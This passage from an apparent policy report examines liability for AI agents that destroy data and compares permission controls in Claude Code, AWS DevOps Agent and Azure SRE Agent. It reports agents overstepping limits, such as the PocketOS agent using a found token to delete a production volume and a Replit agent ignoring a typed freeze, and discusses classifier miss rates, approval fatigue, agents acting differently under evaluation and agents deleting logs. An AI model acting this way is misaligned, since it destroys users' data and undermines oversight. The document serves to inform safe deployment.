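The standard of care may also rise. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's warning that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become established. As staged rollouts and approval gates become normal for agents, vendors will find it harder to justify releasing an agent without them, even in beta.

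### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. Member states must write the directive into national law, and they can't make its protections stronger or weaker unless it allows them to.

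A manufacturer can be liable under the directive without being at fault. An injured person must prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. It explicitly mentions AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. An agent vendor therefore can't escape liability by showing that a volunteer wrote the faulty component.

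The directive also prohibits manufacturers from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, and it prevents national law from capping the amount. A clause that caps recovery at $1,000, for example, would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

A beta label could still affect whether a court finds the product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court must consider its labelling and instructions. But a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A beta label might lead people to expect missing features or slow responses, but they would probably still be entitled to expect that an agent that sorts photographs won't erase them. No court has had the chance to apply the new test to a beta agent.

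Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse. The European Union's example of such misuse is a machine operator who loses concentration. A consumer who approves an agent's twentieth request without reading it has made a similar mistake, so a vendor may have to design for it.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. The defence would be of little help to a vendor that had not finished testing, because the directive disregards what the individual manufacturer knew. After the public deletions of 2025 and 2026, a vendor would also struggle to show that nobody could have discovered this kind of fault.

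### Whether a beta release counts as placing on the market

The directive defines "placing on the market" as first making a product available in the EU. "Making available" means any supply for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The definition has no exception for unfinished products.

A public beta therefore almost certainly counts, even if it is free. A closed test is less clear. The vendor could argue that sharing the agent with a few testers was part of developing it and that it had not yet supplied the agent to the market. That argument is fairly good if the testers work with sample files under the vendor's supervision. It is much weaker if they pay for the agent or run it on their own data, because the vendor is then supplying it for use. The definition also sets no minimum number of customers.

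The directive may apply even if a company tests an agent only on its own staff and so has not supplied it to anyone. It covers products that a business puts into service without first selling them, and it defines a manufacturer to include someone who develops a product for their own use.

The answer also affects which rules apply. If a vendor released a public beta in November 2026 and makes the same software generally available in February 2027, it probably placed the software on the market with the beta and could argue that the 1985 rules still govern the agent. Vendors of older betas may therefore want them to count as market releases, while vendors of newer betas will want the opposite. The definitions do not specify whether a cloud service is placed on the market once or separately for each new customer, so a customer who signs up after 9 December might still be able to rely on the new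 directive.

A major update can also bring an older agent under the new rules, because the European Union treats a substantially modified product as newly made available when it is modified. Unless other product safety rules define the term, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

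Suppose a vendor releases a read-only agent in October 2026 and gives it write access in January 2027. The update increases the hazard because the agent can now delete files. It would probably be a substantial modification unless the vendor had already considered write access in its first risk assessment. Changing the label on unchanged software from beta to GA would not be a modification.

### Defects introduced by updates

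A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The directive restricts this defence for software because vendors can keep changing their products after release. They remain liable for defects caused by updates, upgrades or machine-learning algorithms within their control.

Suppose that in March an agent asks before deleting files, but in April its vendor installs a new model and the agent stops asking. The vendor can't escape liability by proving that the March version was safe. This holds even if another company supplied the new model, provided the vendor authorised it. But a vendor does not take control of an outside tool merely by making it technically possible for customers to connect it.

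Under the directive, manufacturers also stay liable for the harm their products do by acting in unforeseen ways, if they built those products to be capable of it. A vendor could therefore hardly defend itself by arguing that its beta agent had never behaved that way in testing.

### A consumer's files and a company's database

Suppose a woman in France pays €20 a month for a beta agent that organises the files on her laptop. In January 2027, shortly after its first release, the agent deletes 12,000 family photographs. She has no backup, and a recovery firm charges her €900 to restore them. The table compares her claim with the claim of the company that lost a $500,000 database.

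| Question | Consumer's photographs | Company's database |
|---|---|---|
| Can the claimant use the directive? | Yes, as a private individual | No, because it compensates only individuals |
| Does it cover the data? | Yes, if she did not use them professionally | No |
| Does the beta clause limit this claim? | No | The company has no claim under the directive |
| Recovery under the directive | €900, plus any distress that French law compensates | Nothing |
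| Claims outside the directive | Contract or national liability law | Contract or national liability law, subject to any valid cap |

A contractual cap of twelve months' fees would have limited the consumer to €240, and a full exclusion would have left her with nothing. Under the directive, she can recover the whole €900 if she proves her case.

The claimant could find it difficult to prove the defect, since the vendor has most of the evidence. The directive allows a court to order disclosure and to presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. She would not have to explain how the AI system works. If both the agent and the model inside it were defective, she could claim the full sum from either manufacturer.

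Some details could reduce her compensation. If she could restore everything from a backup for free, she would normally have suffered no material loss. If she had negligently contributed to the damage, for example by ignoring an update that would have fixed the fault, a court could reduce the award or refuse it. If she was a freelance photographer who also used the pictures in her business, she could not claim for them, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. It does cover physical property used both privately and for work, so she could still be compensated for a broken laptop, though not for the pictures on it.

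The company has no claim under the directive. A sole trader who lost a customer database would qualify as an individual but would still have no claim, because the data were professional. For the same reasons, the directive would not have helped Lemkin's or Crane's businesses, even if they had been in Europe and the new rules had already applied. The effect of a beta clause on business losses still depends on the contract and national law.

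The directive is less clear about cases where a business loses its users' private data. It excludes data "used for professional purposes" without specifying whose purposes count. If an agent deletes the family albums on a photo-storage service, the users, as private individuals, could sue the agent's vendor without having a contract with it. The vendor might reply that the storage company used the photographs professionally. The users' own purpose seems the better test because the directive aims to protect individuals, but courts will have to decide.

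### California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. If an AI system allegedly harmed a plaintiff, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In a case like PocketOS's, the statute would cover Anthropic as the model's developer, Cursor as the agent's maker and PocketOS as its user. Railway appears to fall outside the wording because it only received the agent's command. Its chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", and the statute probably would not stop Railway from making that argument in court. Railway would still have to answer for its own decision to let software delete volumes without delay.

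The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of anyone winning with the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. It cited one attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger false information about a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Courts were already likely to reject the defence, so the bill was mostly preventive.

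The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025). Under the final text, a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The plaintiff must prove every part of the claim, as before.

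A vendor could therefore still make Amazon's "user error" argument by saying that the customer gave the agent far too much access. It could not defend itself by claiming that the agent acted on its own.

The barred and permitted arguments differ only slightly. A vendor may not argue that the agent chose the deletion on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen such a choice. A beta label could weaken the foreseeability argument, because warning customers about unexpected actions shows that the vendor foresaw them. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

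AB 316 doesn't mention disclaimers or liability caps. It preserves "any other affirmative defense", and a vendor would probably present its beta clause as one. Suppose the company with the $500,000 loss sues for negligence, and the court finds the company 60% responsible because it gave the agent an unrestricted key. AB 316 wouldn't prevent the court from reducing the claim to $200,000 for the company's share of fault, and then to $1,000 by enforcing a cap for beta services.

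### The FTC chairman on agents and responsibility

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while discussing AI agents at a recorded Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that people don't normally treat a tool as the problem when it simply carries out an instruction.

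Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. PocketOS's agent was different, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. But as Brinsa points out, it never exceeded the access it had been given. A company can be responsible because of the access it gives an agent, as well as the instructions.

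These remarks indicate how the FTC may choose its cases, but they are not law. The FTC has not turned them into a rule, and no court has endorsed them. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* therefore goes too far in arguing that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard" for logging what agents do. Detailed logs would still be valuable to any company under investigation.

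Ferguson also told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC should use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In August 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a "dual approach" in which the FTC had cut back enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing false claims about them.

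Ferguson's earlier votes fit this pattern. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because the tool also had lawful uses. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about its AI's abilities. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

Five days after Ferguson's remarks, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating AI developers across the industry over possible dangers to consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers the safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. An investigation does not establish that any company broke the law.

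A beta clause can't bind the FTC, because the agency is not a party to the contract. If a vendor advertises an agent as safe for live data but its contract calls the agent unreliable and untested, the FTC could cite the contract to show that the advertisement was deceptive. A consistent and prominent warning would make such a case harder. This analysis is an inference from the FTC's general powers. An FTC case also might not compensate a particular company for its lost database.

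### The closest ruling on an AI warning

A German judgment from June 2026 is the closest to a court test of a beta label, although it concerns Google's AI search summaries and not an agent. Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected both arguments, held Google liable, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities.

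A vendor that relies on a beta label similarly argues that the user knew the product might be wrong. The German ruling suggests that general awareness of AI errors may not excuse the company that produced them. But a business customer that signs a beta clause has accepted a specific limit on what it can recover, so its vendor has a stronger argument than Google had. A customer whose agent runs without an approval gate may see a deletion only after it has happened, whereas a reader can compare a search summary with its sources before relying on it.

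## Permission settings in Claude Code, AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent

Claude Code and AWS DevOps Agent both gained much wider permissions in August 2026, months after they became generally available. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command by default, but most sessions now start in a mode where a second AI model checks commands instead. AWS DevOps Agent investigates faults in cloud systems. Its built-in tools could not change a customer's infrastructure until then, and a person must still approve every change. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does similar work, but during its preview an administrator could allow it to act without approval.

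### Permissions and release stages

| Date | Release stage | Default permissions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Code becomes generally available | Asks before every file write and command |
| December 2025 | AWS DevOps Agent enters preview | AWS advises customers to grant read-only access |
| March 2026 | AWS DevOps Agent becomes generally available | New access policies, but still no changes to infrastructure |
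| August 2026 | No change for Claude Code | A classifier replaces most approval prompts on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| August 2026 | No change for AWS DevOps Agent | Customers can switch on changes, each with a person's approval |

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. It still asked for approval before every file write and command in 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the classifier as a research preview for Team customers. For a while, a preview feature decided which commands could run in a generally available product. Anthropic could have argued that its $1,000 liability limit for beta services applied to any loss the feature caused.

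Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the default for Enterprise plans and for access through API keys or other companies' clouds. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan and provider in recent versions. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law still start in manual approval.

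AWS (2025) launched DevOps Agent in preview on 2 December 2025. Its documentation at the time advised customers against granting permissions that would let the agent modify or delete resources. AWS (2026) announced general availability at the end of March. Customers had to replace their old access policies, as AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability* explains, and they lost access to their preview chats because of stricter protection of chat histories. The agent's ability to act did not grow, and in June AWS still described its tools as unable to change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases.

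AWS kept the wider permissions, which allow changes, off until an administrator enabled them, while Anthropic turned auto mode on for users who had not chosen another mode and showed them a notice. A company that vetted Claude Code when it became generally available, and set no mode of its own, would have had to vet it again in August 2026, without a new release label to prompt the review.

### Claude Code's permission modes

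Users can choose among six modes, which differ in what Claude Code may do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that the classifier approves; edits normally wait until the user accepts a plan |
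| Auto | Most actions, unless the classifier or a rule stops them |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no classifier; Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments |

Rules can tighten any of these modes. A deny rule blocks a particular tool or command even in bypass mode, and an ask rule makes Claude Code ask a person for approval even in auto mode. Administrators can also choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, but engineers can still switch to auto mode unless a separate setting removes it. Administrators can widen what auto mode allows by listing the company's own repositories, storage and services as trusted, so that the classifier stops treating them as outside destinations.

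Claude Code's permissions menu lists recently blocked actions, and the tool keeps a transcript of each session in a folder on the user's computer. The classifier blocks Claude's attempts to write to those transcripts. A company that wants a central record has to collect the files from its engineers' machines.

### Why approval prompts wear out

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something more substantial to read.

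Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

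The testers worked in an artificial environment, and someone guarding their own company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its new default was safe. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why refusals fell so far within a session, unless the testers were getting bored with the study. That boredom would be much like approval fatigue.

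Many users had already stopped relying on permission prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and most of them had a rule broad enough to let almost any program run. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, long-standing users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as newer users.

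Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same problem. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Vendors should therefore be careful about treating a user's past approvals as a reason to ask less often.

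*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains.

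Permission prompts could be fewer and more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. A message such as "this deletes the volume and its backups" gives an engineer a reason to stop that the command alone doesn't.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is an approval gate in which a classifier model replaces the human reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows reading and most edits inside the project folder, because engineers can review those edits later in version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including commands that reach a database or a cloud account.

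The classifier checks what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad command. It also doesn't receive the contents of web pages or files the agent has read, since an attacker could have planted instructions there. At launch, a fast first stage checked every action and was tuned to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage rechecked only the actions that the first had flagged.

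By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage and `terraform destroy`, the command that wiped Grigorev's course platform. Anthropic also designed it to stop an agent from searching through files for other credentials after a login error, which is roughly what the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the company's volume.

A general request does not count as permission for every step that might fulfil it. If a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block a mass deletion of branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This rule addresses a complaint from practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* that their agents did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

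The classifier also enforces limits that users type into the chat, such as "don't push", by checking each action against them. It is a separate model from the agent, whereas Lemkin's typed freeze on Replit relied on the agent itself to comply. A limit can still be lost in a long session if Claude Code condenses the conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

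When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated run, the blocked action doesn't run.

### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic published these results when auto mode launched and the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

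| Error | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Action beyond what the user authorised, allowed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempt to send data out, allowed | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40 in the sample of 10,000, but it also allowed dangerous actions more often. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent mistaken blocks would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

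The 17% miss rate matters most for someone worried about a deleted database, because it comes from 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped while trying to help. The classifier missed about nine of them, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

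Later results look better than the 17%, but they aren't directly comparable with it because each test used different actions. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The default classifier model has also changed to Claude Sonnet 5.

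Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both figures also cover only flagged sessions.

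Auto mode is much safer for production than bypass mode or approving prompts by habit, but Anthropic concedes that it may be less safe than having an engineer read every command closely. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Changes by AWS DevOps Agent

AWS DevOps Agent had read-only access to customers' systems until 25 August 2026, when AWS added the ability to make changes. In July, Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) found that the agent's access to the most recently added services was all read-only. Takayama (2026) tried the new feature on 28 August in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

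To enable it, an administrator must first register a role for the agent's changes and then turn on a separate setting. The ready-made policy for that role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits almost any operation on any resource, except in nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials.

The agent never receives all of those permissions at once. After proposing a change, the agent waits for an operator to approve or reject it. If the operator approves and the operation is on a list that AWS maintains, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved, limits that PocketOS's all-purpose Railway token did not have.

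Takayama tested the feature with two deliberate faults in a demonstration system. In one, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent found the cause and planned a fix, but AWS's list did not include that operation, so the fix failed even though the role allowed it. In the other, a missing network route broke the connection. The agent asked for approval, Takayama approved the fix, and the application recovered.

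AWS DevOps Agent refuses some operations, including deleting servers, databases, storage and functions, even if the role permits the deletion and an operator approves it. AWS wants people to delete resources with their own credentials. This makes the agent less useful for clearing up unused resources, but an operator can't approve a deletion by mistake. The agent also can't change the limits on its own permissions.

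Administrators can narrow the agent's access by service, resource or region, and can add certain permissions beyond the standard set. AWS warns that if they narrow read access too far, the agent may miss a cause that lies in supporting infrastructure. AWS can also change its ready-made policies. According to AWS's *What's new*, the policy for people who operate the agent automatically gained two permissions on 29 October: a read-only search and the ability to list webhooks (automatic notifications between systems). That change was minor, but customers who write their own policies decide when to accept new permissions.

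AWS keeps two kinds of record for DevOps Agent. A journal logs each reasoning step and action in an investigation, and the agent cannot alter an entry afterwards. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit log, records who made each request to the agent, when, and from which IP address. People investigating an incident could use both to check an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, such an explanation was often the only published evidence.

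A customer has to check the release stage of both the agent and each of its features. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that assesses code changes before they reach production and labelled it a preview, although the agent was already generally available.

### Azure SRE Agent's two settings

Microsoft released Azure SRE Agent in preview in May 2025. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. During the preview, Microsoft kept the agent's permissions separate from the setting for whether it needed approval to act. An administrator gave the agent's own identity either read-only or wider permissions over chosen groups of resources. The agent ran either in review mode, the default, where it proposed each action and waited for consent, or in autonomous mode, where it could act without asking. These details may have changed since the preview.

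If the agent's identity lacked a permission it needed for a task, the agent could ask to use the permissions of the person it was working with for that task. This avoided giving the agent permanent write access, but it made the approval prompt more important, because someone who clicked "yes" by habit approved the action and also lent the agent their own access. If that person was an administrator with very broad permissions, the read-only setting no longer protected much. Azure's activity log records changes to resources and the identity that made them, so it could show afterwards whose permissions had been used.

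### A mistaken deletion and a restart

Suppose an engineer asks for the removal of an old test database, and the agent picks the production database by mistake.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the engineer sees the deletion command and can approve or refuse it. If they approve, it runs with whatever cloud credentials the session can use. In auto mode, the classifier checks the command. It should block the deletion under a default rule that protects databases Claude did not create in that session and the user did not name, but it sometimes makes mistakes. The engineer can clear the block by naming the production database and asking for its deletion. A deny rule that covers the command stops it in either mode. In bypass mode without such a rule, the deletion would normally go ahead at once.

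AWS DevOps Agent refuses the same request, explains why, and may describe how to delete the database by hand. The engineer could still delete the wrong database by following that advice, but they would have to open it with their own credentials, which gives them another chance to notice its name.

A restart suits Azure SRE Agent's design better, because such agents are built for this kind of repair. Suppose a production web application stops responding. In review mode, the agent proposes a restart, an operator approves it, and the agent carries it out under its own identity if that identity has permission. In autonomous mode, the agent can restart the application immediately. Restarting the wrong application interrupts service briefly but usually destroys nothing, so a company could reasonably allow restarts without approval but require approval for deletions.

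### Vendor defaults and the customer's part

| Control | What the vendor supplies | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's commands | A classifier that blocks many production changes | Add deny or ask rules for production, or choose Manual mode |
| Claude Code's credentials | Permission to use a key in the project's settings file with the matching service | Keep production keys out of those files |
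| AWS DevOps Agent's changes | Switched off | Register a role and turn changes on |
| AWS DevOps Agent's role | A broad ready-made policy | Write a narrower one |
| AWS DevOps Agent's deletions | Always refused | Delete resources by hand |

Claude Code leaves more to the customer. Developers routinely delete files and rebuild test systems, so Anthropic could hardly ban deletion as AWS has. Claude Code relies on a judgement about each command, which will sometimes be wrong. Customers can remove most of the remaining danger by giving engineers' everyday sessions a credential that cannot write to production. AWS also makes customers responsible for limiting its agent's roles, but its temporary credentials and ban on deletion still apply if they do this badly.

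Neither product requires a second person's approval by default. In Takayama's test, the same person asked for the network change and approved it. In auto mode, the classifier can let an action run without anyone looking at it. A company that wants a colleague to check production changes, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, has to set up that review itself. For example, it can keep the production credential in a deployment system that accepts only changes a colleague has approved.

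## Government guidance on deploying agents in stages

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies advise companies to give agents access to production in steps and to withdraw it after failures, but they don't specify what an agent must achieve before each step. They also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks, although vendors already sell agents for repairing live systems. The guidance doesn't mention beta or preview labels.

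### What kind of document it is

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published the guidance on 1 May 2026. It is the first joint guidance on AI agents from the five countries involved, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), describes its guidance as recommendations. Ignoring them is not in itself an offence, and the agencies accept no liability for losses that result from following them. They also leave each organisation to decide who pays for an agent's error, and it should set out legal accountability in its own policies.

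The guidance sets no legal standard, but it could still affect a lawsuit. Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks. A company that gave an agent administrator access to production after May 2026 would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care, because six government bodies had publicly advised against it. This is an inference from how negligence claims work.

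### Developers, vendors and operators

The agencies divide their advice by phase of work and name the main audience for each.

| Phase | Main audience | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity; build in points where a person can interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test in a sandbox; prevent agents from changing their own privileges |
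| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Widen access in phases; set fail-safe defaults; deny write access to logs |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions; monitor what the agent does |

Vendors and operators share the last two phases, but the agencies don't say which of them should do what. A vendor may use its contract to settle this in its own favour. For example, OpenAI's terms for its Dots agents make the customer responsible for setting limits and reviewing actions.

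This division gives no separate role to the services that receive an agent's commands. Railway, for example, did not develop, sell or operate the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, yet its API carried out the deletion without delay. The agencies recommend API-level safety policies, but address that advice to vendors and operators.

### The advice on production access

The broadest rule is never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Operators should start with a small set of permitted actions, for instance through a sandbox or a restricted API, and gradually add access and independence. They should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its scope.

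Fail-safe defaults should make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the agent, or the software around it, recognises that a case is uncertain. PocketOS's agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and it went ahead anyway. The agencies have two firmer recommendations for such cases: the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and the agent's permissions should shrink automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

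Agents should also be unable to modify their own privileges. That ban alone would not have saved PocketOS's data, because the agent left its privileges unchanged and used a token it had found in a file. A better remedy, given in an appendix to the guidance, is to replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire when a job ends. The token, which PocketOS had created for one change to its domains, would then probably have expired before the agent found it.

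The agencies want agents isolated in environments where they cannot write to logs. If someone asks an agent to delete logs or audit records, a person should review the request first. Otherwise, an agent could erase the best evidence of its own mistake, and investigators would have to depend on its explanation.

### A patching agent, from sandbox to limited production

The guidance includes a cautionary example of a patching agent that deletes firewall logs at an insider's request, but it has no plan for introducing such an agent safely. The table applies the agencies' advice to a company with 400 servers. The stages and numbers are illustrative.

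| Stage | What the agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Patch disposable copies of servers | No connection to production; testers try to trick it, including with a request to clean up logs |
| Observation | Read which software versions the live servers run, and report missing patches | Its own identity and a read-only credential |
| Proposal | Draft a patching plan | An engineer checks the plan and carries it out |
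| Limited production | Install approved patches on ten low-priority servers | A credential that covers only those servers and expires after the maintenance window; a person approves each restart |

Ten servers are 2.5% of the company's total, so an error in the last stage would affect few servers. Restarts require approval because the agencies include "system resets" in their list of high-impact actions that need a person's review.

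Protecting logs from the agent takes more work. Software that installs patches usually needs administrator rights on the server, and those rights normally allow it to edit any logs on it. The company therefore has to copy each log entry to a separate system as the server writes it. If an insider gets the agent to delete the firewall logs, the copies will still be on the other system.

Suppose the seventh server fails to restart after a patch. The company should return the agent to the proposal stage, so that engineers go back to carrying out its plans themselves until they know what went wrong. This doesn't repair the server, which has to be restored from a snapshot taken before the patch. The agencies also recommend being able to restore an earlier version of the agent, which would help if a recent model update caused the fault but wouldn't repair the server either.

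The company should also ask whether it needs an agent. The agencies advise considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, and conventional software can install approved patches on a schedule. An agent is more useful when a patch fails and someone has to find out why.

### No threshold for the next stage

The agencies don't specify a number of successful patches, a maximum error rate or a minimum trial period for moving from ten servers to 100. One company could widen access after 20 successful patches and another after 2,000, and both could say they had followed the advice. An agent that fails one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 patches without a failure.

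The agencies also don't define which failures should send an agent back to the previous stage. A company can decide this before the trial starts, when nobody is under pressure to excuse a bad result. Researchers have proposed numerical thresholds, but a single official number would hardly suit both a print server and a hospital's patient records.

Graduated autonomy depends on evaluation, but the agencies warn that current methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. They conclude that these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

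This is a good argument for a limited trial in production, which gives more realistic evidence than a sandbox. But a short trial can miss rare errors, so the company should keep the narrow credentials and separate logs at every later stage, however well the agent has performed.

### Low-risk tasks and agents for production

The agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out much of the work AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent are meant to do. Changing a network route to restore a failed application is not low-risk, and even a read-only investigation may expose customer data contained in logs.

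Other parts of the guidance would make little sense under such a strict reading. The agencies recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, and that high-impact operations use temporary credentials. They also ask designers to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks cannot "autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". A workable interpretation is that an agent may do low-risk work alone but needs a person's approval for anything more serious. This interpretation is more favorable to the products, although the agencies could have stated it much more clearly.

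AWS DevOps Agent nearly meets that looser standard, because a person approves each change, the credentials are temporary and the agent will not delete databases. Azure SRE Agent's autonomous mode, as it worked in preview, would meet it only for low-impact actions.

Claude Code's auto mode only partly fits the guidance. The agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and Anthropic's classifier is similar to that agent. But the agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the classifier can let such an action through by mistake. A company that wants to follow the guidance therefore needs an ask rule for production.

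### Why the agencies want caution, and whether existing controls suffice

The agencies' main reason for advising staged deployment is that autonomy increases the impact of design flaws, misconfigured permissions and incomplete oversight. An agent can chain tools in a sequence nobody anticipated, so that a small error becomes a large one before anyone notices. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In effect, they ask customers to treat every agent, including those in general availability, as an immature product.

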